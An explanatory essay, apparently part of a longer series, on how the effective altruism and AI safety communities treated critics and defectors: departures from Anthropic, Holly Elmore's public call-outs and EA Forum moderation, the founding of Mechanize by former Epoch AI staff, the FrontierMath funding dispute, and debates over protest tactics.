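In 2022, Branwen thought Amodei's plan was roughly to keep the best models private and sell the second-best. At the time, that sounded like restraint. Now that a company can use its private models to build the next ones, some of the people closest to those models are also afraid of keeping the best ones private.

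### How many people have broken with Anthropic?

Nobody has counted the former allies who have broken with Anthropic, and those who make the news are a poor sample. Only a few former employees are known for their doubts, among them Sharma, Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh, who wrote a letter to former colleagues. If a hundred more had left quietly for the same reasons, they would equal only about 2% of the present staff. The protest was small for a company as famous as Anthropic, and many of the protesters may never have supported the company. Some of Anthropic's critics in the community, such as Habryka, already opposed it years ago and aren't former allies.

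Meanwhile, well-known members of these communities have kept joining Anthropic. Karnofsky joined in 2025, and Joe Carlsmith announced his move in the same month that Samin published his post. The model-testing organisation METR still works closely with the company but has also criticised it publicly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as employees, and the next month METR said that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up.

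Mowshowitz may speak for many people in between. He calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" that has made real sacrifices to take bold stands and has also done deeply disappointing things. He thinks it can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. He attributes the disagreement over Anthropic to different expectations about how hard it will be to make AI safe. Those who think care and competence will be enough can reasonably see Anthropic as the best hope, with some faults to fix. If the problem is much harder, Anthropic's virtues don't help very much.

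The number of people who stay at Anthropic is also a misleading measure of support for it. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept working there. Carlsmith took his job while writing that no company should be doing this work, and the employees in the Axios report who want training to stop have stayed. Many of them seem to agree with the critics about the danger but disagree about whether resigning would reduce it.

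## What happens to members who condemn colleagues for their jobs?

Mikhail Samin complained about a company, but Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, condemns the people who work at such companies, including some former friends. She says she lost a community she loved because of the campaign. Many of the people she criticised reply that she insulted her own supporters and then treated their annoyance as proof that she was right.

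Critics like Elmore may face counter-arguments, downvotes, a warning from moderators, the loss of friends or a refusal from funders. A downvote is much less serious than a lost grant, and the evidence is far better for some of these responses than for others, though Elmore tends to describe them all as one hostile reaction. Anyone can check the public part of the dispute on the EA Forum, which preserves the dates, the scores and most of the text.

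### Ten years in the movement

Elmore organised effective altruists at Harvard, where she earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology. She then spent three years working on wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank whose main client was Open Philanthropy. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, she describes thinking about how evolution might have made other animals feel pleasure and pain differently.

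Elmore defended the movement for most of that time. A month after FTX collapsed, she used *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), a page of her brief posts, to ask members to stop taking out their dismay on each other. She told them they wouldn't purify themselves by tearing down everyone else's efforts.

Holly Elmore began working on AI in April 2023, after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, according to The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Within months she had organised two protests, one against Meta for releasing its models openly and one before the British government's AI summit. She later wrote that pursuing PauseAI had forced her to quit her job at Rethink Priorities. It is unclear from this whether Rethink Priorities objected to the campaign or she just couldn't do both.

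Elmore's first painful public dispute was with another critic of the AI companies. On 12 February 2024 she led a protest at OpenAI, which had changed its usage policy and was now dealing with the Pentagon. Her press release had wrongly said that OpenAI had broken its charter, which would have been much more serious than changing the policy. She corrected the mistake and told the protesters. Samin, who had attended, argued that even the corrected message was misleading, because OpenAI was only helping with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. He wanted the community to set up a way to prevent such "unilateral decisions". Elmore replied that PauseAI US wasn't an effective altruist organisation and wouldn't submit to the community's oversight. She was deeply hurt, and Samin said he was sorry about that but stood by his point. He later wrote the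 long case against Anthropic, so loyalty to the AI companies can hardly explain his criticism.

### From "wake up and quit" to a moderator's warning

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, posted on 9 April, Elmore (2025) told employees who hoped to influence an AI company that they were deluded and should "wake up and quit". In 2016 she had thought it was worth trying to get safety people into OpenAI, while the company was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thought ChatGPT had ended that chance by giving the companies a valuable product and a race to win.

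On 13 June 2025 Elmore wrote that effective altruism had "a serious courage problem". She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing the AI companies, and that many of them valued belonging to a tech elite above the fate of the world. Denkenberger, who ran his poll on pausing AI two months later, suggested in reply that she was disappointed in a minority who wanted to speed AI up and was wrongly blaming everyone. He also cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought a pause would do more good later. Elmore told him he was looking for "permission to stay on this corrupt be-the-problem strategy".

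A moderator on the Forum's staff then told Elmore that her attack on Denkenberger seemed unprompted, since he hadn't yet given his own view of a pause, and objected to "this sort of accusation without evidence". The moderator suggested that she "take a step back from this thread", and from other threads too if they frustrated her. In the same message, the moderator listed things she was free to do, including criticising ideas, expressing hurt, holding powerful people to account, and accusing people of harm when she had some evidence, and called some of her posts among the best on the Forum.

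Elmore later wrote that the moderators had reprimanded her "for being upset about many of you being the problem". Their words don't really support this, since the moderator objected to what she had said about one man's motives and expressly allowed her to be upset. But the advice to stay away from any thread that frustrated her was quite broad, especially since her whole subject is frustrating. Elmore replied that the Forum wasn't a safe space for her either, because she had met "snobby discouragement" on everything she had written since she began advocating a pause.

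She kept her account and all her posts. She says the Forum's staff curated one of her posts, highlighting it for readers, in the same week as the warning. But she mostly stopped commenting because she didn't want to risk losing her account, so the warning had some of the effect of a ban.

### "Sellout"

When Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, Elmore responded on X with the word "Sellout". She called his long explanation "grade A cope".

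She explained herself the following year in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, speaking to Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is a member of PauseAI US. She said Carlsmith had given every reason not to take the job and then taken it. She couldn't stand that people congratulated him. She thought he was a moral philosopher who knew better, and that he had joined because Anthropic was the most exciting place to be and nobody would punish him for it.

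Elmore's complaint about the congratulations is partly fair, because listing the objections to a decision doesn't answer them, and an audience can easily mistake candour for a good argument. But her account of Carlsmith's motives is a guess. Someone can list ten objections to a decision and still think the reasons for it are stronger, so the list isn't a confession. Carlsmith had also said that he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, which Elmore's summary leaves out.

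She told Shapira that the remark had provoked strong reactions and that magazines wrote about it, which surprised her because she didn't consider it especially harsh. At least one writer on AI safety found it useful. He had felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding, and her verdict made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving.

Elmore says the episode began her "call-out phase". Seven months earlier, she had told AI company employees in general that they were deluded, so the main change was that she now named people. In the 2026 interview she criticised Amanda Askell (the philosopher who leads the writing of Claude's constitution), Daniela Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and, at his own invitation, Shapira.

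### Fundraising and farewell

Near the end of 2025, Elmore returned to the EA Forum seeking $1 million for 2026. She had a staff of three and a yearly budget of about $440,000. She had skipped that year's donation election, in which Forum users vote on how to divide a pot of money among charities, mainly because her father was dying and she had no time. She said she also hadn't made it a priority because the year before, she had spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions and done very well in the voting, but hadn't won any of the money.

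In an appeal for money, she told readers that they had lost the plot, that they were tedious to deal with, and that she was already beating them in argument. She wrote that a group that had been "kind of my extended family" had made her choose between them and doing the right thing.

On 24 December, Elmore (2025) published *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, about an imaginary Forum user of 1858 who excuses an uncle for owning slaves, wants a job running a plantation and scolds an abolitionist for bad manners. She posted her farewell the same day. In it, she said that anyone who worked at an AI company could no longer be her friend, though they could still contact her to pass on damaging information or to get help leaving. She wouldn't go to parties where she had to be nice to them. She also said she had been a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change an AI company from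 within while she tried to change effective altruism from within.

### Donors, supporters and the word "you"

Some of the people Elmore dismissed had funded her work. One reader replied to her farewell that he had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and that she was unwise to dismiss people like him. Another, who was donating at the time, agreed that some effective altruists were making extinction more likely and should stop, but he objected to being lumped in with them.

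One reader of the fundraising post told Elmore that her anger was driving away people who might have sympathised. Elmore accused him of "threatening not to care about a problem in the world" because she had made him uncomfortable. A third person then explained that the reader had made considerable sacrifices to work on AI risk, and that he and a member of Elmore's own team had joined a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress. This third person said he would have recommended the reader to Elmore for a job in Washington.

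Others, who had never defended an AI company, objected that Elmore's "you" included them. One went through her sentences and marked the ones that were false about him. She had written that she knew his arguments "in and out", for example, but they had never discussed the subject.

Elmore replied in a separate post that people can't enjoy the benefits of a common identity and then disown it when someone assigns blame. She argued that a small core decides what effective altruism funds and recommends, and that everyone who adopts the name lends it their reputation. In her view, anyone who dislikes what the core does can leave and keep their friends. This argument is reasonable against someone who recruits for the movement or lives on its grants. It is much weaker against a donor to malaria charities who reads the Forum, and it makes little sense against somebody who gives thousands of dollars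 to stop AI. One reader who mostly followed global development said he used the label because he was committed to finding the best way to help others, and hadn't signed up for the rest.

Some people also agreed with Elmore, at least in part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had by then left OpenAI, gave a "Big +1" to the gist of her complaint about courage. He said he had struggled with the same thing, especially at OpenAI, and that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with AI companies when he thinks it improves safety, said that people in AI policy were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. A reader of the farewell post, who tentatively disagreed with Elmore overall, thought that conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons more members didn't speak against working at AI companies.

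These three men were explaining why people keep quiet, and none of them said that anyone had punished Elmore. But Kokotajlo and Kran had first-hand experience of the places they were talking about, and neither had much to gain by saying this on a forum full of their colleagues.

### What the votes show

After the fundraising post, one commenter went through Elmore's scores to see whether the community was against her. The April post had scored only +3, but on 60 votes, so many people had voted for it. Two of her comments saying the movement was too close to the AI companies had scored +51 and +39. Some others had negative scores. The table also lists the scores of several other pieces.

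| Date | What Elmore wrote | Karma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Post arguing for public campaigning on AI safety | 263 |
| February 2024 | Defence of how she handled the error about OpenAI's charter | 22 |
| 9 April 2025 | Post telling AI company staff that they are deluded and should quit | 3 |
| 9 April 2025 | Comment under that post, explaining why safety jobs have stopped working | 17 |
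| 13 June 2025 | "Courage problem" | 39 |
| 24 December 2025 | Comparison with people who tolerated slavery | −23 |

The two entries for 9 April are the most useful to compare because they have the same author, thread and conclusion, but the comment gives reasons and the post is mostly orders. Readers preferred the comment, which suggests that manner mattered. But the accusation of cowardice in June was about as rude as the April post and scored much better. One possible reason is that the April post told a particular group to give up their jobs, while anyone can think that it is other people who lack courage. Posts and comments also reach different readers, so small differences in score mean little.

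Voters rarely explain their votes, but Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher with long experience in effective altruism, explained why he downvoted the April post. He thought the advice was overstated and probably harmful, and he disliked that Elmore was pushing people towards a conclusion instead of giving them information. He also said he had upvoted some of her comments and was curious why she thought everyone became corrupted, since that didn't match what he had seen. His reply has 52 points. His one vote reflected objections to both content and tone, so the vote total can't show how much each mattered to sixty voters.

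The total doesn't show how many people approved, either, because some votes count for more than others. Jason, a frequent commenter on the Forum, says his strong vote counts for nine points. Sixty votes that add up to +3 could come from 45 people who each added one point and 15 who subtracted 42 between them, or from 15 people who added 48 between them and 45 who each subtracted one.

In practice, downvotes make a post hard to find once its score falls below zero. Jason compares this to a vote to end a debate. He usually agrees with the result but wonders whether such unequal voting power improves it. When Elmore linked to her later posts, she said readers might have missed them because they were "already downvoted to hell".

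The donation election is better evidence of support, because people were directing money. Jason, writing on the funding site Manifund, increased his donation to PauseAI US after seeing it ahead of every other existential-risk group in the 2024 vote. Voting was still open, so this wasn't the final result, but such a high ranking shows that the community had not simply cast Elmore out.

Elmore replies that the Forum isn't the community that matters. She thinks its younger and less involved users like the idea of a pause about as much as the public does, and that the hostility comes from the Bay Area core. She could be right, but Forum votes don't show where a voter lives or works, so they can't test this.

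### Moderation of other users

The Forum's moderators have treated other people more severely than they treated Elmore. EA Forum's *Moderator Comments* include a three-month ban for a user who was repeatedly rude after a warning, and a six-month ban for a user called Eugenics-Adjacent, for "flamebait and trolling". Eugenics-Adjacent wrote mostly against what they saw as groupthink in effective altruism. Will Aldred, the moderator who announced that ban, said he was slightly worried that he was making the Forum more of an echo chamber, but that trolls overrun most online spaces unless someone prevents it.

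Aldred had also joined the discussion of Elmore's April post. When a reader asked why AI companies paid such high salaries to people who weren't really helping, Aldred explained Elmore's argument that these employees might do nothing for safety and still help the company build a product that sells.

Elmore had guessed at another user's motives, an offence the moderators find awkward. JP Addison, another moderator, wrote in a different dispute that he wouldn't say motives were never relevant, but that questioning them "immediately becomes personal". The rule puts critics of AI company jobs at a disadvantage, because they argue partly that money, status and friendship distort people's judgment, and it is hard to argue that about a specific person without questioning their motives. Elmore could have made the argument about members in general, as she had two days earlier without a warning from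 the moderators. The rule therefore restricts specific accusations more than general ones, and specific accusations are the ones an innocent person would most want protection from.

Cheng (2025) notes in *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* that the community is densely connected, so a moderator will often know somebody involved in a dispute. The moderation team adopted the policy on 25 July, about a month after the warning to Elmore. Under it, moderators should declare their connections to the people involved and hand the case to a colleague if a connection is close. Nothing suggests that the Elmore case prompted the policy, or that the moderator who warned her had a conflict of interest.

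### Friends and funders

Elmore is the only person in this story who has publicly announced the end of a whole class of friendships. She also said she would mute or block many people elsewhere online. By her own account, she had also expelled the more radical founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts.

People certainly withdrew from her too, but there is less public evidence of it. According to the notes for the Doom Debates interview *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (September 2025), her protests had strained some of her closest relationships in AI safety. One commenter on the fundraising post said he had probably muted her on X more than a year before, because her posts had become more combative and less careful, but he also called her a person of courage and integrity. Former friends who stopped inviting her to things would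 leave no public record, so the evidence almost certainly understates how much people withdrew. Their withdrawal would also have hurt more than downvotes, because she had lived among these people. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington, though she said her main reason was to be near elected officials.

In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* (2024), Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons". She says she approached the foundation in 2023 and proposed a pause as a new cause to look into, as she had learned to do at Rethink Priorities. The answers made no sense to her, and she later concluded that the foundation was serving Anthropic's interests.

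Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down for funding in 2023, about two years before she called anyone a sellout, so it can't have been punishing her for that. It may have disliked the idea of a pause or of protests, or thought her proposal wasn't good enough. She also had no existing grant for this work to lose. Other funders with ties to the community did fund it. Elmore has confirmed that the Future of Life Institute supports PauseAI US, and she has named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk, as another backer. When a commenter wrote that she was having trouble raising money, she corrected him and said the group's finances were probably healthier than those of charities that depend on Open Philanthropy.

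### Cremer and Kemp

Elmore's case doesn't show how much people were reacting to her tone. Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge are a helpful comparison because they made their criticisms in an academic paper, *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021. They argued that a "techno-utopian" outlook held by a small, unrepresentative group dominated the study of existential risk, and that the field should become more diverse and democratic. They criticised well-known scholars by name but didn't condemn anyone for taking a job.

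In a post on the EA Forum that month, Cremer and Kemp said that it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Some readers accused them of bad intentions and poor scholarship. Others, often senior people in the field, tried to stop its publication, mainly because they feared that it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether those fears were justified. They also thanked the many effective altruists who had read their drafts carefully and disagreed politely.

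Two people who controlled a lot of funding replied in the comments. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, said that publishing such criticism wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Holden Karnofsky agreed, said he was glad they had published the paper, and added that whoever had warned them about funders hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy.

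Both sides may have been telling the truth. Scholars who depend on a funder's money can start warning each other without any threat from the funder, and Karnofsky couldn't know what every grant recipient was saying in private. His statement is evidence against deliberate retaliation, but it can't rule out that a colleague quietly stopped collaborating, which Cremer and Kemp reported had actually happened. They named nobody, so the people they had in mind never gave their side. If their account is accurate, though, even polite critics can lose friends, and tone can't fully explain what happened to Elmore.

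### Critics who hid their names

Some critics avoid the risk by using a pseudonym. In January 2023 a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published *Doing EA Better*, a very long attack on the movement's concentration of money and power, its deference to leaders and its handling of criticism. They said they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers. Later that year, authors writing as Omega published critical reviews of AI safety organisations, beginning with Buck Shlegeris's Redwood Research. They thought Redwood had produced disappointing results for its funding, lacked senior machine learning researchers and had problems with its working culture.

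Both pieces scored well on the Forum, so it is hard to argue that its readers punish criticism of leaders or safety organisations as such. But a pseudonym protects its user from the consequences that matter most. We can't tell from the votes whether Redwood or its funders would have held the review against an author who later applied for a job.

The pseudonymous Agrippa made a complaint similar to Elmore's in *Agrippa's Shortform*, asking why they kept meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers and AI salespeople" when the community had supposedly agreed that such work was bad. But Agrippa named nobody and, writing under a pseudonym, couldn't lose any friends over it.

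The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* forbids anyone to reveal an anonymous user's real name, and moderators can ban people who do. This rule suggests that the site's managers want anonymous criticism to be possible, but it doesn't show how dangerous it would be for critics to use their real names.

ConcernedEAs' fear affected how they published, but it is weak evidence of how often retaliation happens. If critics all hide, few will be punished, whether the danger is great or imaginary. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had the same difficulty some years earlier, when he answered a set of anonymised complaints that the movement ignored people of low status. He asked for examples, and a commenter called the request a dodge, asking whether critics were expected to name people they considered low-status or not rigorous enough. The employee doubted that the movement suppressed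 criticism, because posts attacking its main organisations were among the most popular on the Forum. But he had heard from many people who were reluctant to speak publicly. They were often prominent members with uncontroversial opinions, who had more reputation to lose and attracted more criticism when they wrote.

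## How has the community treated members who turned to speeding AI up?

In April 2025, Holly Elmore called Tamay Besiroglu a traitor, seven months before she called Joe Carlsmith a sellout. Besiroglu was a co-founder and associate director of Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks and forecasts AI progress. He had just announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize, a company that would help AI take over people's jobs. "How could you?" Elmore asked him on X, according to Fortune. She wrote this well before what she calls her "call-out phase".

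Epoch AI's *Our funding* shows that Epoch had by then received about $13 million from Open Philanthropy, which had filed the grants under the risks of advanced AI. Some members therefore thought that money given to make AI safer had helped train people who would speed it up.

### What the founders planned and believed

Besiroglu's co-founders were Ege Erdil, another Epoch researcher, and Matthew Barnett, who had already left Epoch. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents would attempt long office tasks while coping with colleagues and interruptions. Training would reinforce whatever behaviour scored well. In the launch announcement, which Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* reproduces, the company set a goal of "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. It measured its market by the wages people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and over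 $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu said the company would start with white-collar jobs because physical work would need robots, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

The founders had been open about their views. In an EA Forum post written when GPT-4 was a leading model, Barnett said that making AI safe would probably be fairly easy. He doubted that any single AI could overthrow the world's governments, and expected AIs with strange values to seek legal rights and trade with people. He wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, but he thought the real trade-off was far more favourable. Besiroglu and Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was also one of their investors, that they didn't expect an AI that could do every remote job until 2040 or later.

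If Mechanize's founders are right about AI timelines, the company could make ordinary work cheaper for years without bringing superintelligence much closer. Mowshowitz thinks they are badly wrong, but he accepted that starting the company made sense given what they believed.

People who had known Mechanize's three founders disagreed about whether the founders had changed sides. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said they had never seemed opposed to acceleration or especially in favour of safety. "I don't feel betrayed," he wrote. Besiroglu told Richard Ngo that the founders hadn't belonged to the AI safety community. Ngo conceded that this made them a less central example of his complaint, but thought they had benefited enough from the community for the complaint to stand. Oliver Habryka replied to Lin that the founders had clearly communicated safety priorities online.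 He cited a remark by Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, that he took AI risks seriously. Sevilla didn't join Mechanize, so his remark is some evidence of how Epoch presented itself but very little evidence of what the three founders thought.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch had already lost some people's trust that winter. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) made of unpublished mathematics problems, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. An Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and Fortune (2025) reported Besiroglu's apology.

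OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see all the questions, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. But the contract doesn't excuse Epoch for telling only some contributors that an AI company was paying, because it never stopped Epoch from telling them all.

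OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. The worry remained because a company with a good test can run it on many small experimental models and keep the designs that score best, without training on the answers. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, thought a number of the contributors cared about safety and would have refused to help if they had known about OpenAI's access. Others thought the public needed a hard test of what AI could do, and that this was worth a little acceleration.

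Some readers were already suspicious when Besiroglu announced Mechanize three months after his apology. Nat Friedman, one of Mechanize's investors, had also paid for FrontierMath's pilot. This shows that the same people kept doing business with each other, but it isn't evidence that anyone planned Mechanize while writing the benchmark.

Ngo saw a more general problem. He wrote that AI safety people are good at finding ways to exert power over AI, such as tests of dangerous abilities, and that somebody then uses them. Measuring whether an AI can do a job takes similar skills to teaching it the job.

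### Barnett's defence

Barnett complained on the EA Forum that a prominent member had called him a "sellout and traitor" just for co-founding an AI startup, Mechanize. A commenter named Michael replied that the reason was instead that Barnett had taken money meant for AI safety and was allegedly using the results to do the opposite of what the funders wanted. Michael first described the funders as wanting to slow AI down. He changed this to wanting to understand AI trends in order to make AI safer after he was corrected by Chris Leong, a regular Forum writer who was also critical of Mechanize.

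Barnett denied the charge. He said that Mechanize was a new company with its own investors, had received no charitable money, and didn't plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that an employee should owe lasting agreement to his employer's past funders. Even if Barnett owed them that, the grant had never, as far as he knew, included anything about slowing AI. He concluded that the anger looked ideological or tribal.

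Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that grant money had gone to Mechanize. The claim about tools is harder to check. Leong pointed out that the word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation, and Barnett took this as another accusation without evidence. The two organisations' work overlapped somewhat. Epoch had run pilot benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), and Mechanize soon concentrated on automating software engineering. The founders therefore probably used what they had learned at Epoch, as nearly everyone does after leaving a job, but the overlap doesn't show that they took any data or code.

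Barnett's argument rebuts the idea of a lasting duty, but his critics needed to claim only one that fades after a few years. One commenter imagined a lawyer who lets an environmental charity train her, then goes straight to a timber company for a large payout. Many people would call that shabby even if her contract allowed it. Governments often make officials wait before taking certain private jobs, partly because even the appearance of a conflict of interest is damaging. The commenter would still not have blamed Barnett, and with good reason, because the imaginary lawyer seemed to be on the charity's side, whereas Barnett had argued against the usual fears about AI to the same people who now felt let down.

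### Can an unwritten purpose bind a grantee?

The published grant records support Barnett's account of the wording. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes a grant of $1.96 million for general support and lists no condition about slowing AI. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* describes a later grant of $4.1 million over two years for research on "the trajectory and impact of AI". The full agreements could contain further terms, but no critic cited any.

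Even without a written clause, a donation's purpose can bind the people who encouraged the donor to rely on it, though it mainly binds what they do with the donation. Suppose a laboratory raises money by describing its research on malaria, and the donor gives it general support. The laboratory can't decently spend the money on perfume, because its description led the donor to expect malaria research. But a chemist who leaves the laboratory to join a perfume company has broken no promise.

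Epoch did encourage some such reliance. *Announcing Epoch*, its 2022 launch post on the EA Forum, said that it would help grantmakers, policymakers and researchers make better decisions about AI strategy. A reader asked how it would avoid creating hype about bigger models. Epoch replied that on at least three occasions its staff had dropped a project or cut information to avoid drawing attention to a topic, but added that AI safety people had become too secretive. A donor who read this could expect Epoch to take some care about acceleration, but could not expect its staff never to work on it afterwards.

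Epoch made this pitch in the name of its seven founders. Besiroglu was one of them and later helped to run the organisation, but Barnett and Erdil were not founders. If anyone owed the donors more than the research they had paid for, Besiroglu owed it much more than Barnett did, and at least one commenter on the Forum said so.

Epoch itself may have owed its donors more than any individual did. It had raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, and Sevilla said that he had grown more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more. One commenter asked whether an organisation in this position should offer to return its unspent money. Another asked in reply whether 80,000 Hours should then refund its donors for turning towards AI. If every change of mind required a refund, research groups would have a financial reason to avoid research that might change their minds. Epoch's donors also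 got the forecasts and data they had paid for, so their case for a refund was weak.

### Epoch's answer and its standing

When Mechanize's founders announced the company, Epoch AI publicly wished them luck, which some community members took as approval. Sevilla gave a fuller answer that June. He wrote that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would be good for society, and that it was not a company incubator. He said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize, and that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to go their own ways. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Sevilla said Epoch might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there, but he mentioned no such deal with Mechanize.

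Leong was more concerned about trust than about property. He called Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons". Forecasting groups need staff who disagree about AI risk, or their forecasts will repeat what the funders think. Other researchers also need to speak freely to those staff. Both become harder if people suspect a sceptic will use what he learns to profit from the AI boom. Yarrow Bouchard replied that Leong was asking for the impossible, since people who really disagree about the danger will also disagree about which companies are harmful. David Mathers thought Epoch could look for people who expect AI to take decades but still don't want to hurry it. Such people exist, but hiring only them would exclude Barnett's view from the forecasts.

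Leong also predicted that Epoch would probably find it harder to raise money. So far its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has hardly been put off, even though Mechanize's founders had supposedly misused its money. According to Epoch AI, Coefficient gave it about $26 million in 2026, including a $22.7 million grant in October that was almost as large as all of Coefficient's earlier grants to Epoch together. Epoch might have received even more without Mechanize, and a large grant doesn't show whether researchers now talk to Epoch's staff less freely.

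### Was the anger tribal?

Some of the community's treatment of these members was at least careless. People upvoted Michael's accusation before anyone had shown that Mechanize used Epoch's results, and Barnett was entitled to resent having to disprove it. He called this way of handling accusations "cult-like", then admitted that the phrase had probably made things worse.

Members' reactions to Barnett were mixed, however. Leong asked readers to stop voting one of Barnett's comments below zero, because his defence deserved a hearing even though Leong found it unpersuasive. Another commenter judged Elmore's tweet "pretty unreasonable" and held it against her, not Barnett. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, initially welcomed Mechanize because he preferred AI for particular jobs to a general superintelligence. Ngo replied that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialised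 he had heard a company describe.

Believing that AI may kill everyone is also reason enough, without any tribal loyalty, to be angry at someone who speeds it up. Mathers pointed out that projects begun to reduce the risk have often ended up pushing AI forward, so the worry needn't be dogmatic. Barnett argues that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders complained that their critics had no standard argument for them to answer.

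### Why safety staff get a milder reception

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, many people congratulated him. Elmore treated him much as she treated the founders of Mechanize, but most members who objected to Mechanize plainly saw a difference.

Expected harm explains part of the difference in treatment. A safety researcher may speed AI up as a side effect, while Mechanize set out to do so. But Anthropic was already advancing AI far more than a new startup could, and one commenter found it strange that anyone expected Mechanize to matter much, given how often ambitious startups fail. In Denkenberger's small poll that summer, a fair number of members found even capabilities jobs at AI companies acceptable. If people judged only by how much an employer speeds up AI, they should have been harsher towards Anthropic's capabilities staff than towards Barnett.

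An Anthropic employee on the Forum distinguished Anthropic from Mechanize by motive, arguing that Anthropic's founders had explicitly set out to make AI go well, while Mechanize mostly made no altruistic claims. This is a little unfair to Barnett, who had given an altruistic argument that most of his readers rejected. The reaction to Sevilla suggests that the content of the motive mattered. He stayed at Epoch and started no AI company, but he wrote on X that he "selfishly" wanted faster AI partly because it might come in time to help his older relatives. Several members were disappointed that he wasn't more impartial. Jeff Kaufman replied that he couldn't recall any effective altruist advocating complete impartiality between strangers and loved ones. Another commenter thought nobody would have complained about Sevilla's love for his family if he had been more worried about AI.

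Loyalty best explains the word "traitor", which makes sense only for someone who was once on your side. Lin had never seen the founders as safety advocates and didn't feel betrayed. A Forum user who hadn't considered Epoch part of the community wasn't very upset either, though he also shared some of the founders' views, which could explain his reaction. Hobbhahn had also left Epoch, with experience and a reputation much like Besiroglu's, but the critics of Mechanize didn't accuse him of taking anything from the donors. They objected to what the founders left to do, and either loyalty to a cause or fear of the consequences could explain that equally well.

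Carlsmith and the founders of Mechanize differed in their work, motives and opinions, so comparing them can't separate these explanations the way experiments on how groups judge deviant members try to. A closer comparison would be an identical company whose founders had never taken effective altruist money or posted on the Forum. Many companies are trying to automate work, but community members have had much less reason to argue about whether strangers at those companies are good people.

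## How do members disagree over protest and shaming, and do such tactics work?

Members who want to slow AI down disagree about whom they should persuade and how rude they can be. Some prefer to advise officials quietly. Others march or block doors, and Holly Elmore tells people who work at AI companies that they should be ashamed. Many think those who use other tactics are damaging the cause, and several groups have expelled or disowned people over these disagreements.

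### Experts or crowds?

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that safety advocates were turning to the public because they had won few recent victories, and that they wouldn't be able to control the movement they started. He thinks a badly run popular movement could ruin the field's best assets, which are the credibility of its experts and the vague support most people already give to regulating AI. He also expects a broad movement to stop campaigning about the risk of extinction, because the demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, have little to do with it.

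Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that Congress will pass something about AI anyway, and that the organised groups who turn up will decide what is in it. The safety community can't match the industry's money; one network of pro-AI political committees has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy therefore wants allies who are worried about jobs, surveillance and their children. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, also wants to start from what parents and workers already fear. His main worry is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to that subject.

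In a 2025 survey that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. This supports both Leicht's fear that a coalition would bargain the issue away and McCoy's view that the issue is too weak to win alone. The coalition would also have to unite groups with little in common. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* mentions Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns fighting data centres and researchers writing reports on the singularity.

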